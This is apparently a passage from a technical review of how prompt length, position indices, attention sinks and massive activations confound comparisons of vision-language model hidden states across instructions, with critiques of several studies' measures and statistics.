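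Zhu and colleagues instead varied δ, the spacing of the image tokens, in the pretrained InternVL3 8B. As δ rose from 1/256 to 1, the average score over 12 benchmarks stayed between 75.0 and 75.9. The score for questions about infographics varied more, ranging from 67.7 to 71.7. Since this model was trained with all these spacings, another model's scores might change more.

Indices beyond the range a model saw in training do far more damage. Ge and colleagues fine-tuned InternVL2 2B on inputs of up to 32,000 tokens and tested it on longer ones. At 64,000 tokens it scored 25.9 with δ = 1 and 42.5 with δ = 1/16, which kept the image indices low. At 16,000 tokens the scores were nearly the same, 62.3 and 62.9. Adding one sentence to an instruction will not take an ordinary prompt out of the trained range.

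A longer instruction moves the intact image back by a few positions, which none of these experiments tested. They also measured answers rather than hidden states. Their results suggest that a shift of eight positions will rarely change a model's answer. But a normalized distance between hidden states can change even when every answer stays the same, so the shift could still affect an onset layer based on that distance.

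### Setting the indices by hand

Many implementations accept the position indices as a separate input, so in the example above the researcher can start the image at index 40 under both prompts. The longer prompt fills all the indices before the image. The color prompt leaves eight of them unused, and the researcher has to choose where to put the gap.

A gap right after the system message moves the color prompt to indices 29 to 39 and keeps its words as close to the image as before. A gap after the instruction leaves the prompt at indices 21 to 31 and puts its words eight places further from the image. The gap works best where the longer prompt has its extra words. If they are at the beginning, a gap there gives "color" the same index in both runs. The color prompt and the long color prompt share few words, so no single gap can align them fully. In Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL, the researcher must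 set all three indices and number the text after the image to match. In a model with learned absolute positions, the gap gives the image the same stored vectors in both runs, which removes the difference at the input.

Chien, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding-Aware Token Pruning*, used the same idea for another purpose. They deleted half of the image tokens to save computation and tested whether models could still locate an object from a description. LLaVA-1.5 scored 56.1 percent with all tokens, 51.4 percent when the remaining tokens kept their original indices, and 15.3 percent when they received new consecutive indices. On GQA, a benchmark of general questions about images, the corresponding scores were 61.9, 61.4 and 60.4. Renumbering the remaining tokens therefore lowered the score by 36.1 points on the location task, which requires coordinates, but by only 1 point on GQA.

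The drop to 15.3 percent reflects a scrambled image layout as well as a shift, because the method sorted the tokens by importance before numbering them. Chien and colleagues tested shifting and scrambling separately, without deleting anything, and each reduced accuracy on the location task.

Their results also help show whether gaps in the numbering harm a model, which rarely sees any in training. In another model, Shikra, they deleted every second image token and let the others keep their indices. Accuracy fell from 87.7 to 80.1 percent, so the gaps and the missing tokens together lowered it by less than 8 points. When they deleted the same number of tokens by importance, again keeping the original indices, accuracy fell by 38 points. Most of that larger loss must come from which tokens were missing, because both cases had gaps. These gaps were inside the image, however, and a gap between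 the system message and the instruction could act differently.

A researcher can check this by running the color prompt twice, once with normal position indices and once with eight indices skipped after the system message. The tokens are identical in both runs, so any difference beyond rounding comes from position alone. The difference at each layer also provides the missing measurement of the shift's effect, which the researcher can compare with the effect of eight real words.

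One could instead avoid gaps by giving the extra words fractional position indices, but this looks riskier. Ge and colleagues found that smaller position steps for text tokens alone made their model worse at tasks that focus on images, and smaller steps for both text and image tokens made it unstable.

Keeping the indices fixed does not make the two prompts equally long. Under the longer prompt, every image token can still attend to eight more tokens, and the arrays still have a different size, which can change the rounding. In *ASTERISM*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems in a related test of whether models use all the images in a question. They turned some images uniformly gray instead of removing them. This kept the number, order and size of the images the same, so the number of tokens and every index also stayed the same.

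The choice of replacement still affected accuracy. On questions that do not require several images, showing one image and replacing the rest with gray ones kept a median of 78 percent of the accuracy gained by adding all the images to the text. The figure was 65 percent when unrelated pictures replaced the rest. The same trade-off applies to instructions, because filler that equalizes their length adds content of its own.

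## How do attention sinks and the size of hidden states affect the comparison?

Extra words before the image shift its position codes and take attention away from other tokens. The amount they take depends on *attention sinks*, a few tokens that receive a large share of the attention in almost any prompt. Many sinks also have far larger hidden states than other tokens, which distorts the usual measures of distance between prompts.

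### What an attention sink is

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "attention sink" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They wanted text-only models to process endless text with limited memory, so they kept only the keys and values of the most recent tokens. Once the first tokens dropped out of memory, the perplexity of Llama-2 13B, which is lower the better a model predicts text, was 5,158. It was 5.40 when the first four tokens were kept and 5.60 when four line breaks replaced them, so the content of these tokens hardly mattered. Xiao and colleagues argue that softmax makes attention weights sum to one even when no earlier token is relevant, and that the surplus goes to the first tokens because nearly all later tokens can attend to them.

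In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) then found that the hidden states of such tokens contain a few enormous entries. They call an entry a massive activation if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median at that layer. In Llama-2 7B, the largest magnitude was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. The massive activations were always in dimensions 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first period or line break. These activations behave like constants that the model relies on. Setting four of them to zero destroyed the model's ability to predict text, but setting them to their average values left its perplexity unchanged at 5.47.

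### How the first token becomes a sink

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trace how a few entries of the first token's hidden state become huge in text-only models. Under the causal mask, the first token can attend only to itself, so the attention step applies the same linear map to it in every prompt. This map turns its hidden state toward a direction that an early feed-forward network (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) strongly amplifies. Later layers carry the huge entries along almost unchanged until one of the last layers cancels them.

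Before each attention step, the model rescales every hidden state to a standard length. The first token's huge entries make its other entries tiny after rescaling, so its key is nearly the same in every prompt. In many heads, the other tokens' queries match this key better than any other key.

In Qwen2.5 7B, the text model underlying Qwen2.5-VL 7B, the huge entries appear in the fourth and fifth of the 28 layers and disappear in the last two.

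Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, dispute part of this account. The account assumes that a gate inside the feed-forward network passes the first token's values on almost unchanged, but they found this to be roughly true in only one of six models. They attribute the amplification to a single entry of the network's input, which is entry 894 in Llama 3.2 1B. When they fed the network random vectors and moved the largest value into that entry, massive activations appeared. Moving it into entry 0 or entry 1742 did not produce them. An instruction contrast does not depend on which explanation of the amplification is right.

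Sinks can exist without massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with an extra normalization step, which reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520. The share of heads with a sink fell only from 46.0 to 44.7 percent. A model whose hidden states look ordinary may therefore still have strong sinks.

The first token normally can't carry information about the instruction because it can't attend to later tokens. In *BOS Summary*, Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) let it attend to the whole prompt at one layer, and the sink then weakened while tokens with content received more attention. Without this change, if both prompts start with the same system message, the first token has the same hidden state under the color prompt and the long color prompt, but it competes with more tokens for attention under the long one.

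### What extra tokens take from the others

Suppose an image token gives the sink a weight of 450 and every other visible token a weight of 1, before the softmax turns the weights into shares. With 300 other visible tokens, the sink receives 450/750, or 60 percent, of the image token's attention. This share is realistic, since Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, measured 40 to 65 percent in seven vision-language models, though for attention from the question rather than from image tokens.

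The table compares how adding eight tokens to a 12-token instruction affects the first image token and a late one. If we leave out its attention to itself, the first image token attends only to the sink and the instruction.

| | Late image token | First image token |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tokens besides the sink | 300 → 308 | 12 → 20 |
| Share of each such token | 0.133% → 0.132% | 0.216% → 0.213% |
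| Joint share of these tokens | 40.0% → 40.6% | 2.6% → 4.3% |

For the late image token, each share falls by about 1 percent, and the joint share hardly changes. For the first image token, the joint share rises by almost two thirds. The joint share matters because sinks typically have value vectors close to zero, so nearly everything an image token gains from attention comes from the other tokens. The first image token could therefore receive up to 64 percent more, while the late one could receive less than 2 percent more.

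The same eight words affect the top left of the picture, where the sequence of image tokens begins, much more than the bottom right. If the red heart is at the top left and the blue cross at the bottom right, prompt length will change the heart's tokens more, even if the task affects both equally. Varying the objects' positions across pictures prevents this position effect from being mistaken for a difference between shapes. A system message also reduces the contrast. With 20 more tokens ahead of the instruction, the first image token's joint share rises only from 6.6 to 8.2 percent.

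In the earliest layers, the sink has not yet formed. If all weights were 1 there, the extra words would reduce each share by 2.6 percent for the late image token and by 38 percent for the first. Once the sink appears, extra words reduce the other shares less, so the effect of prompt length can change abruptly at that layer for reasons unrelated to the task. Real weights are not uniform, however. Xiao and colleagues found that the first two layers of Llama-2 7B attend mostly to nearby tokens, so the instruction would affect late image tokens even less.

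### Sinks among the image tokens

Image tokens can become sinks too. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, noticed that text tokens in LLaVA-1.5 7B attended strongly to a few irrelevant patches, which stayed the same whether the text token was "knife" or "cup". The hidden states of these patches had massive activations in dimensions 1415 and 2533, the same as the start token of the underlying Llama-2 model. Kang and colleagues therefore score each token by

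φ(x) = max |x(d)| / √(mean of all squared entries of x),

where d runs over the known sink dimensions, and they call a token a sink if φ is at least 20. A hidden state in this model has 4,096 entries, so a score of 20 means that a single entry accounts for at least 400/4,096, or about 10 percent, of the squared length. Image sinks appeared from layer 2 on. Blocking the text tokens' attention to them had little effect on performance, while blocking the same number of random image tokens greatly reduced it.

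LLaVA-1.5 receives the image before the question, so we can't tell from the fixed locations whether an instruction placed before the image could move these sinks.

Vision encoders also produce tokens with unusually large states. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) found that the language model made little use of these encoder sinks. Other image tokens became the language model's sinks when the second layer's feed-forward network turned them almost exactly toward the direction of the start token. The encoder's sinks are the same under both prompts. The language model's sinks could in principle depend on an earlier instruction, but their states were already nearly the same at the input from one image to the next, with cosine similarities above 0.95. This suggests that which patches become sinks is largely settled before the instruction can act.

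Removing either the encoder's sinks or the language model's image sinks left LLaVA-1.5 7B's average benchmark score at 52.7 or 52.8. When the language model's image sinks were removed, the attention they had received shifted to sinks in the system prompt. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025), however, reports that the encoder's sinks play a crucial role in vision-language models. Both findings could be right if these tokens carry information that the benchmarks rarely require.

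Zhang, Martin and colleagues found strong image sinks in seven of ten vision-language models, and whether a model had them depended largely on its language model. InternVL3 8B and InternVL3.5 8B share a vision encoder but build on different language models, and sinks took 2 percent of the attention within the image in one and 24 percent in the other. The size of the hidden state did not reliably identify sinks. Its AUROC averaged 0.80 and was as low as 0.25 in one model, which is worse than guessing. Comparing each image token's key with the key of the text sink, after subtracting the mean image key from both, gave an AUROC of at least 0.99 in every model with sinks. It is therefore risky to apply the threshold of 20 to a new model family without checking it.

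In Gemma 4, the number of tokens in a prompt can determine which ones serve as sinks. Most of the model's layers use a sliding window, which lets a token attend only a limited distance back, so a question placed after a large image cannot attend to the start of the prompt. A few image tokens then replace the text sink. When Zhang, Martin and colleagues shrank the image until the whole prompt fit into the window, a third to half of the question's attention in these layers returned to the text. By the same logic, if only some image tokens can attend to the start token, adding eight words before the image prevents eight more from doing so.

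Sinks also hide task effects in attention maps. Song and Yoo (2026), in *SAGE*, gave models the same image with different prompts. The early and final layers attended to nearly the same few regions for every prompt. In the middle layers, attention moved to a menu board when the prompt asked for the price of an espresso, and to a clock when it asked for the time. The prompt may still affect the early and final layers, because a sink can dominate the map while the remaining weights change. In Qwen3-VL 8B, at the layer with the strongest sinks, the image token that received the most attention was never on the relevant object. After Zhang, Martin and colleagues removed the sinks' influence, it was on the object in 47 percent of images, although the model's answers barely changed.

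### Can the wording move a sink?

In most instruction contrasts, the prompts open with the same system message, so they share a first token. Without one, the color prompt would start with "Focus" and the long color prompt with "Please". Even that difference should matter little in many models. Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed almost every vocabulary item of seven text-only models in first position, and over 98 percent developed massive activations there. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that sinks persist even when the whole input is random tokens.

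Removing the special start token that some models expect is riskier. In *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the share of heads that give the first position more than 0.3 of their attention. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the start token changed this share only in the first two layers. From the third layer on, it was 95.4 percent with and without the token. In Mistral 7B, the share over all layers fell from 87 to 2 percent, which Peng and colleagues attribute to the sliding window used in Mistral's training. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) offers a different explanation, based on models trained for the study. Those that always had a start token in first position during training lost the sink without it. Under either explanation, both runs of a contrast should begin with the same start token.

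Some models have massive activations at punctuation as well as at the first token. Sun, Chen and colleagues found them only at the first token in Llama-2 13B, but also at the first period or line break in Llama-2 7B. In Mixtral 8x7B they occurred at various delimiters and at words such as "and" and "of". *House of Cards* (2024) reports that putting a start token in front of a sentence in Llama-2 7B removed the massive activations from the sentence's first word, "Summer", but not from the first period.

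In a model like Llama-2 7B, a period in the system message would become the second attention sink before the instruction begins. Without a period there, the period in the color prompt could become the second sink, and if that were deleted too, a later token would. In a model like Mixtral, the "of" in the color prompt and the "and" in the long color prompt could both become sinks shortly before the image.

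Repeating one word is a common way to lengthen a prompt, but it can create attention sinks as well, which makes it a poor choice of filler. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a word repeated many times, such as "the", draws about as much attention in the middle layers as the first token normally does.

All these tests used only text, so they don't show how punctuation before an image affects the image's own sinks. Researchers can check this in their model by listing the sink tokens at every layer under both prompts. The check should include the final prompt token, which in many chat formats is a line break. If that token is a sink, normalization will make it look nearly the same under every prompt.

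### Why raw distance, normalized distance and cosine disagree

Hidden states usually become longer with depth as the layers' updates accumulate, but those of sink tokens grow suddenly. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) shows that the length of the first token's hidden state and the attention the token receives jump together around layer 2 of Llama-2 7B. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also finds that massive activations emerge in a single layer, and that their direction stays stable afterwards.

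Length enters the three common measures differently. If x and y are the hidden states of one token under two prompts, then

‖x − y‖² = (‖x‖ − ‖y‖)² + 2‖x‖‖y‖(1 − cos(x, y)).

Raw distance is the square root of this. It reflects differences in both length and direction, and it grows if both states grow. Cosine similarity ignores length. The invented values below show how much these two measures and the normalized squared distance (here relative to the squared length of x) can differ.

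| Layer | Length of x | Length of y | Raw distance | Normalized squared distance | 1 − cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 14 | 50 | 50 | 5 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 24 | 100 | 110 | 10 | 0.01 | 0 |

Although both columns describe the same states, a reader would conclude from the raw distance that the effect of the instruction grows with depth, and from the cosine that it fades.

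A good argument for the cosine is that, as Peng and colleagues note, the model rescales each state before the next attention or feed-forward step, so that step receives only the state's direction. But a state's length still matters, because an update of a given size changes the direction of a long state less than that of a short one.

Image tokens already have large norms when they enter the language model. *From Senses to Decisions* (2026), which studied a model for video and audio, found larger hidden states at video and audio tokens than at text tokens in layer 0. Fan and colleagues found that the norms of image tokens with image-specific content match those of the language model's middle layers. This fits with *LatentLens* (2026), which found that image tokens often keep a cosine similarity above 0.8 to their own input through the middle layers, while text tokens soon lose most of their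 similarity to their input.

Suppose the updates under two prompts differ by a vector of length 5. The normalized squared distance is 0.0025 at an image token whose hidden state has length 100, and 0.25 at a text token whose hidden state has length 10. A low curve at the image tokens is therefore not evidence that the instruction affects them less than it affects the final prompt token, and using the same threshold for both would tend to give the image tokens a later onset.

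### How one large entry hides a change

The vectors x = (1000, 3, 4) and y = (1000, 4, −3) share a large first entry. Without it, they are perpendicular and their cosine similarity is 0. With it, the similarity is 1,000,000/1,000,025, or 0.999975, and the normalized squared distance is only 0.00005, which could be mistaken for rounding error. The raw distance is 7.1 in both cases, so it still reflects the difference between the smaller entries.

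Raw distance fails when the large entry varies. In Llama-2 7B, the largest massive activation averaged 2,557 across texts, with a standard deviation of 141. Although that is less than 6 percent of the average, even a 1 percent change in the first entry of the example above would contribute more to the distance than the other two entries combined.

Large entries in the hidden states have affected an actual comparison of instructions. In 2026, researchers used text-only prompts to ask models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Tulu 3 families to copy a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word. They measured the cosine similarity between the hidden states and a direction that represents the word. The results for Gemma 3 were very noisy until they subtracted its mean activation, estimated from 50 prompts that only asked for copying. The other two families did not need this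 correction. A single mean worked for all the tokens of the reply, so the large entries probably occurred at most of them, not just at a few sinks.

Raw cosine curves are also easy to overinterpret. In *Phase Diagram of Vision Large Language Models Inference*, Wei, Shi and Inoue (2024) averaged the cosine similarity between image and text tokens at each layer of InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5. The curve rose, dipped slightly, rose again and fell near the end, which they interpret as four phases of processing. The last phase may well be preparation for the output, as they propose, but massive activations also disappear near the end of many models, and any direction that most tokens share raises all the similarities. Subtracting that shared direction would show how much of the curve remains.

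### What each remedy discards

*Centering* subtracts a mean state from both x and y at each layer. In the three-entry example, subtracting (1000, 0, 0) brings the cosine back to 0. It leaves the raw distance unchanged, since (x − μ) − (y − μ) = x − y. Both prompts must share one mean, because a separate mean for each would remove the average effect of the instruction, which the experiment is meant to measure. Centering deals poorly with image sinks. If one of 256 image tokens has an entry of 2,000 and the others have about zero in that dimension, the mean is about 7.8. Subtracting it leaves about 1,992 at the sink and gives every other token an artificial entry of about −7.8.

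*Removing sink tokens* from the analysis works better in that case, provided the same patches are left out under both prompts, but it discards whatever those patches show. Kang and colleagues found 90.5 percent of sink tokens in the background of one set of photographs, compared with 82.9 percent of all image tokens, so sinks are only somewhat more likely than other patches to lie in the background, and some will lie on objects. The loss would be more serious in Gemma 4, because its image sinks have values of ordinary size and the model uses them.

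*Removing sink dimensions* keeps every patch but leaves out certain entries of each vector, 1415 and 2533 in LLaVA-1.5 7B and 458 and 2570 in Qwen2-VL 7B. This discards anything else those entries encode, and it can exaggerate differences in what remains. In the example, the last two entries look completely different between the prompts, but they make up only 0.5 percent of the vector's length after the model rescales it, so the change may have little effect on the next attention step. The sink entries should be left out only when computing the distance, because setting them to zero inside the model can destroy its performance, as the Llama-2 experiment showed.

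*Scaling by layer noise* divides the distance between two tasks by the distance between two prompts for the same task, layer by layer. This makes layers with large and small hidden states comparable, but it discards the absolute size of the effect and becomes unstable where the noise is small. If the task distance is 0.001 and the noise is 0.0001 at layer 3, the ratio is 10. At layer 20, a task distance of 0.2 and noise of 0.05 give a ratio of 4, although the task distance is 200 times as large. The result also depends heavily on how the noise is measured. Using only rounding error as the noise makes almost any change of wording look like a task effect, while using a very loose rewording can hide a real one.

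## How much of a measured change comes from length alone?

A longer instruction can change the hidden states through rounding, position codes and attention sinks, even when the task stays the same. To judge a reported effect, we want to know how much of it these three explain together. The most direct estimate comes from text-only models. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (Ovcharov, 2026) compared prompts with and without worked examples, then replaced the examples with random text of the same length.

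### Replacing the examples with random text

Worked examples sometimes make a language model less accurate, possibly because they push its hidden states away from the right answer. If so, larger shifts should reduce accuracy more. But in this study the prompts with examples were 5 to 8 times as long as those without, so some of the shift could come from length.

Ovcharov therefore gave 12 models a set of 204 Ukrainian news texts to sort by topic, under three prompts: the question alone (Q), the question with examples (E), and the question with random text (R). If h is the hidden state at the position where the model gives its answer, then

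total shift = 1 − cos(h(Q), h(E))

random-text shift = 1 − cos(h(Q), h(R))

content delta = total shift − random-text shift.

Ovcharov attributes the random-text shift to length and the content delta to the examples' content. The length share below is the random-text shift divided by the total shift, calculated from the published values. The last column shows how many percentage points of accuracy the examples added. Two models gave no usable answers.

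| Model | Total shift | Random-text shift | Length share | Accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.319 | 0.252 | 79% | −2.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 14B | 0.295 | 0.179 | 61% | – |
| Mistral 7B | 0.451 | 0.205 | 45% | 47.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.325 | 0.106 | 33% | 37.3 |
| Falcon3 7B | 0.327 | 0.103 | 31% | 29.4 |
| Nemotron 8B | 0.277 | 0.064 | 23% | 26.0 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.219 | 0.047 | 21% | 26.0 |
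| Falcon Mamba 7B | 0.035 | 0.007 | 20% | – |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.201 | 0.033 | 16% | 35.0 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 0.610 | 0.087 | 14% | 23.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.109 | 0.014 | 13% | 2.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.157 | 0.017 | 11% | 14.7 |

The abstract gives length's share of the shift as 40 to 79 percent, but only the top three models fall in that range, and the median is 22 percent. The main text gives a much more accurate range of 14 to 79 percent.

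The share due to length varies too much between models for a correction measured in one to work in another. Within the Qwen3 family, it falls from 33 to 11 percent as model size increases, but Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model tested, has the highest share. Llama was also the only model that Ovcharov ran with its weights compressed to 4 bits, so we can't tell whether the model or the compression caused the high share.

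### Does the control change the conclusion?

Ovcharov's main result is that, across the ten models with usable answers, the total shift hardly predicted how much a model gained from examples (a correlation of 0.20), but the content delta predicted it fairly well (0.65, p = 0.043). Ovcharov concludes that studies without a length control risk getting the relationship backwards.

However, the paper labels 0.20 as an ordinary linear correlation and 0.65 as a rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models. Calculations from the table show that the control raises the linear correlation from 0.37 to 0.42 and the rank correlation from 0.41 to 0.64. The control therefore helps, but less than the reported rise from 0.20 to 0.65 suggests.

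The improvement in the rank correlation comes entirely from Llama. Without Llama, the total shift and the content delta rank the other nine models in the same order, so the rank correlation is 0.51 for both. Ovcharov names Granite as the most influential model and reports that the correlation drops to 0.50 without it. By the published table, the correlation rises to 0.86 without Granite and drops to 0.51 without Llama, so Ovcharov may have mixed up the two models.

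For Llama itself, the control does suggest a different interpretation, because most of the shift also appeared with random text. Without the control, Llama's above-median total shift and drop in accuracy would look like harmful distortion. When Ovcharov then blocked attention from the final token to the examples, accuracy rose from 55.9 percent (114 of 204 texts) to 59.3 percent (121). Accuracy without any examples was 58.3 percent (119), so the differences are small. The paper concludes both that Llama barely processes the examples and that their content harms it. These claims are hard to reconcile, and a small content delta doesn't establish the first one.

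### Why the subtraction does not isolate content

Cosine distances do not add up. Let q, r and e be the three hidden states, each scaled to length 1. Then

content delta = (1 − cos(r, e)) + (e − r)·(r − q).

The first term is the distance between the two equally long prompts, which is what we want to know. The second is positive if the examples push the state further in the direction random text already moved it, and negative if they push it back. Suppose random text turns the state 40 degrees one way and the examples turn it 40 degrees the other way. Both shifts are 0.23, so the content delta is zero and the length share is 100 percent, even though the two states are 80 degrees apart.

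In Llama, the random text turned the state by about 42 degrees and the examples turned it by about 47. Depending on the directions of those turns, the distance between the two resulting states could be anything from 0.005 to 0.98. The content delta of 0.067 therefore doesn't show whether the examples produced almost the same state as the random text or a completely different one. Ovcharov had already computed both states, so he could have measured the distance between them, 1 − cos(h(R), h(E)), without further runs.

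Content deltas are also hard to compare across models. Large shared entries like those in Gemma 3 shrink the total shift and the random-text shift by roughly the same factor. This leaves the length share about the same but lowers the content delta, so a low content delta may only mean that a model has such entries.

Ovcharov notes that random text also differs from examples in its entropy, mix of tokens and lack of syntax, and suggests shuffled examples or examples with wrong labels as finer controls. The length share therefore includes the model's reaction to gibberish, which probably inflates it. Falcon Mamba illustrates the problem. It is a state-space model, which carries a running summary from token to token and has no attention, so neither attention sinks nor rotary codes can explain its random-text shift. Yet its length share, 20 percent, is close to the median. At least in this model,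 the shift must come from how the extra tokens change the running summary, and that depends on which tokens they are.

For the color prompt and the long color prompt, these percentages are at best a rough guide. The long version adds nine words to a sequence of about 300 tokens, or 3 percent, whereas Ovcharov's prompts grew several times over. Ovcharov also reports one value per model rather than one per layer, so the results can't show whether length would move an onset layer.

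### A similar share from a different measure

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) compared plain questions with the same questions under a roleplay instruction to answer falsely. It measured residual rank, which is computed from a matrix whose rows are the hidden states of all tokens at one layer. The matrix's singular values reflect how far the rows extend along different directions. Residual rank is the fraction of the singular values' sum that comes from all but the eight largest.

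Across 20 geography questions in Qwen2.5 1.5B, residual rank averaged 0.160 for the plain prompts and 0.238 for the roleplay prompts. When Nyoma padded the plain prompts to equal length by repeating "Note:", their average rose to 0.179. By this estimate, length explains 0.019 of the 0.078 difference, or 24 percent. All 20 roleplay prompts still had a higher residual rank than their padded counterparts.

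This measure depends on length by construction. A prompt of eight tokens has at most eight nonzero singular values, so its residual rank is always zero. Repeating one word probably raises the measure less than adding ordinary text would, because the new rows resemble each other, so length's true share of the change may be above 24 percent. The roleplay prompts also had different wording, so the rest of the change isn't all due to deception.

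*Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) used a more natural control, replacing a reminder to avoid a reasoning error with an unrelated reminder of about the same length. The unrelated reminder produced smaller or inconsistent changes in the model's internal features. This again suggests that length explains only part of the effect, though the paper doesn't estimate how much.

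### When length reverses a comparison

Length can matter even more when the longer text also contains more information. Nadolskis, Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2026), in *Predictor Construction Can Reverse Multimodal Neural Contrasts*, used brain scans of two people who had each viewed 10,000 photographs. They asked how much the visual features of a photograph help to predict the brain's response once a written description is already available:

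Δ(L) = r(V + L) − r(L).

Here r(L) is the correlation between the measured response and a prediction from the description alone, and r(V + L) is the correlation when the prediction also uses visual features from an image network. Both are corrected for noise in the scans. The better the description alone predicts the response, the less the visual features can improve the prediction.

The researchers took spoken descriptions, kept only a random selection of words in their original order, and recomputed Δ in brain regions that respond to places.

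| Description | Δ, person 1 | Δ, person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 random words | 0.248 | 0.239 |
| 20 random words | 0.145 | 0.144 |
| 41 random words | 0.093 | 0.092 |
| full text | 0.084 | 0.078 |
| average of eight 10-word selections | 0.120 | 0.116 |

The apparent contribution of vision falls by two thirds as the description gets longer, even though the photographs, brain responses and visual features stay the same. In the last row, the language model never received more than 10 words at a time, yet averaging eight selections closed 78 and 76 percent of the gap between 10 words and the full text. Eight selections cover about 89 percent of the words in a typical description, and averaging also reduces noise. So most of the effect of a longer description comes from better coverage or less noise, and little of it requires a long input.

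Matching the length of the descriptions reversed a comparison between two types of description. When Nadolskis and colleagues used one short caption and one full spoken description, vision added more beyond the caption than beyond the spoken description, by 0.012 in one person and 0.015 in the other. When they joined four captions to match the length of the spoken description, vision added less beyond the captions, by 0.031 and 0.023. The result changed by roughly three times its original size, so it makes little sense here to describe the effect of length as a share of the original difference. They don't attribute the whole reversal to length, because the four captions also come from four writers and repeat one another.

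When the researchers cut each spoken description to the length of a caption, Δ still depended on which part they kept. Keeping the opening words and keeping a passage from the middle gave values about 0.02 apart, which is more than the original difference between captions and spoken descriptions.

An instruction contrast has the same logical structure but a different mechanism. The people in the scanner were viewing photographs, and the researchers used the descriptions only to predict their responses, so a longer description could change the prediction but not the response. A longer instruction can change the measured states themselves. The extra words in the spoken descriptions also add detail about the picture, while those in the long color prompt add nothing to the task. The drop from 0.248 to 0.084 therefore does not show how far a longer instruction moves an image token.

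### What is known about image tokens

No published study appears to estimate how much of the measured change in image tokens comes from length alone in instruction-first models. Zhang and colleagues kept the lengths equal when they replaced the request, so that comparison doesn't measure the effect of length. They found a numerical length artifact in image-first order, but it doesn't show how length affects image tokens when the instruction comes first.

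Song and colleagues compared the shape and color prompts with a caption of the form "An image of red heart and green triangle and blue cross." The caption has 11 words and each prompt has 10, so length should matter little in this comparison. Their empty-string control differs much more in length, but they used it only for the probe, not to measure how far the image tokens moved.

In *VLCache*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) saved computation by storing an image's keys and values after one text and reusing them after another. Errors accumulated because each token draws on all the outdated ones before it. Recomputing only the first 2 to 5 percent of the image tokens kept accuracy about the same as recomputing all of them. This suggests that most of what the preceding text changes at the image tokens, whether through length or content, has little effect on benchmark answers.

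In *Keep Images in Sight*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) separate two components of length, position and added text, but only in their effect on a model's answers. They put 32,768 tokens of unrelated essays between an image and the question about it, and Qwen2.5-VL 7B's score on reading documents fell from 93.5 to 52.6. When they kept the essays but rotated the image's keys as if the question followed directly, the score rose to 76.8, recovering 59 percent of the loss. The share recovered varies by task, and on GQA the same correction slightly lowered the model's score.

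Xu and colleagues also changed positions without adding any text. Moving the question 8,000 positions later reduced InternVL3 2B's accuracy at detecting objects by 11.2 points, while moving the image's keys 8,000 positions earlier reduced it by 0.4 points. Both edits add the same distance between question and image, but moving the question also takes it further from the system message. The effect of a position shift therefore depends on which other distances change with it. Xu and colleagues placed the image first and used shifts about a thousand times larger than a few extra words would cause, so their numbers don't apply to the color prompts.

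Three prompts would be enough for a first estimate at the image tokens: the color prompt, the color prompt with a neutral sentence in front, and the shape prompt with the same sentence in front. The distance between the two color prompts measures the effect of the added sentence at each layer, and the distance between the two longer prompts measures the effect of changing "color" to "shape" at equal length. Neither measurement requires subtraction. Repeating the test with several other sentences would show how much their content matters.

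## How much does wording matter when the task stays the same?

Two instructions can set the same task in the same number of tokens and still produce different hidden states. "Focus on the color of each object" and "Consider the color of each object" mean much the same thing, but the model starts from a different vector for the first word, which can affect the hidden states of every later token. New wording can also change how the tokenizer splits the text and whether the instruction mentions something in the picture.

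### Spelling, spacing and punctuation

Tokenizers usually have separate entries for "color", "Color" and "color" with a space in front, each with its own vector. A misspelling such as "colro" probably has no entry, so the tokenizer splits it into pieces. This makes the prompt longer and shifts any image after the misspelling to a later position.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, made one to three small edits to a prompt and measured how far its hidden state moved in 11 text-only models with up to 4 billion parameters. In Qwen1.5 4B, typing errors moved the state most, followed by changes to spacing, capital letters and punctuation. Replacing one to three words with synonyms moved it least. In another test, edits that shifted tokens out of alignment had more effect than replacing a single token with a synonym. An edit that a human reader would overlook can therefore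 move the hidden state more than a new word does. But the synonym edits left most of the prompt unchanged, so a complete rewording might well move the state further than a typo.

The distance between prompts with the same meaning also grew with depth, from near zero to about 70 in Llama 3.2 3B. Liu and Chu conclude that language models push such prompts apart, whereas an image classifier pulls pictures of the same class together. I don't think their measurements support this contrast. They scaled the classifier's vectors to length 1, so no distance between them can exceed 2. The 70 must therefore be a distance between unscaled vectors, which grows with the length of the hidden states. This problem doesn't affect the ranking of the edits, which compares distances at the same layer.

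Differences between a model's internal states on two prompts affect its output. When Liu and Chu forced those states to be equal at one layer, the model's predictions depended less on the wording.

### Phrasing

*Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) tested controlled types of paraphrase on five language models and 120 tasks. Changes to word forms and vocabulary consistently improved accuracy, even after controlling for length, but some paraphrases of the same prompt made performance collapse.

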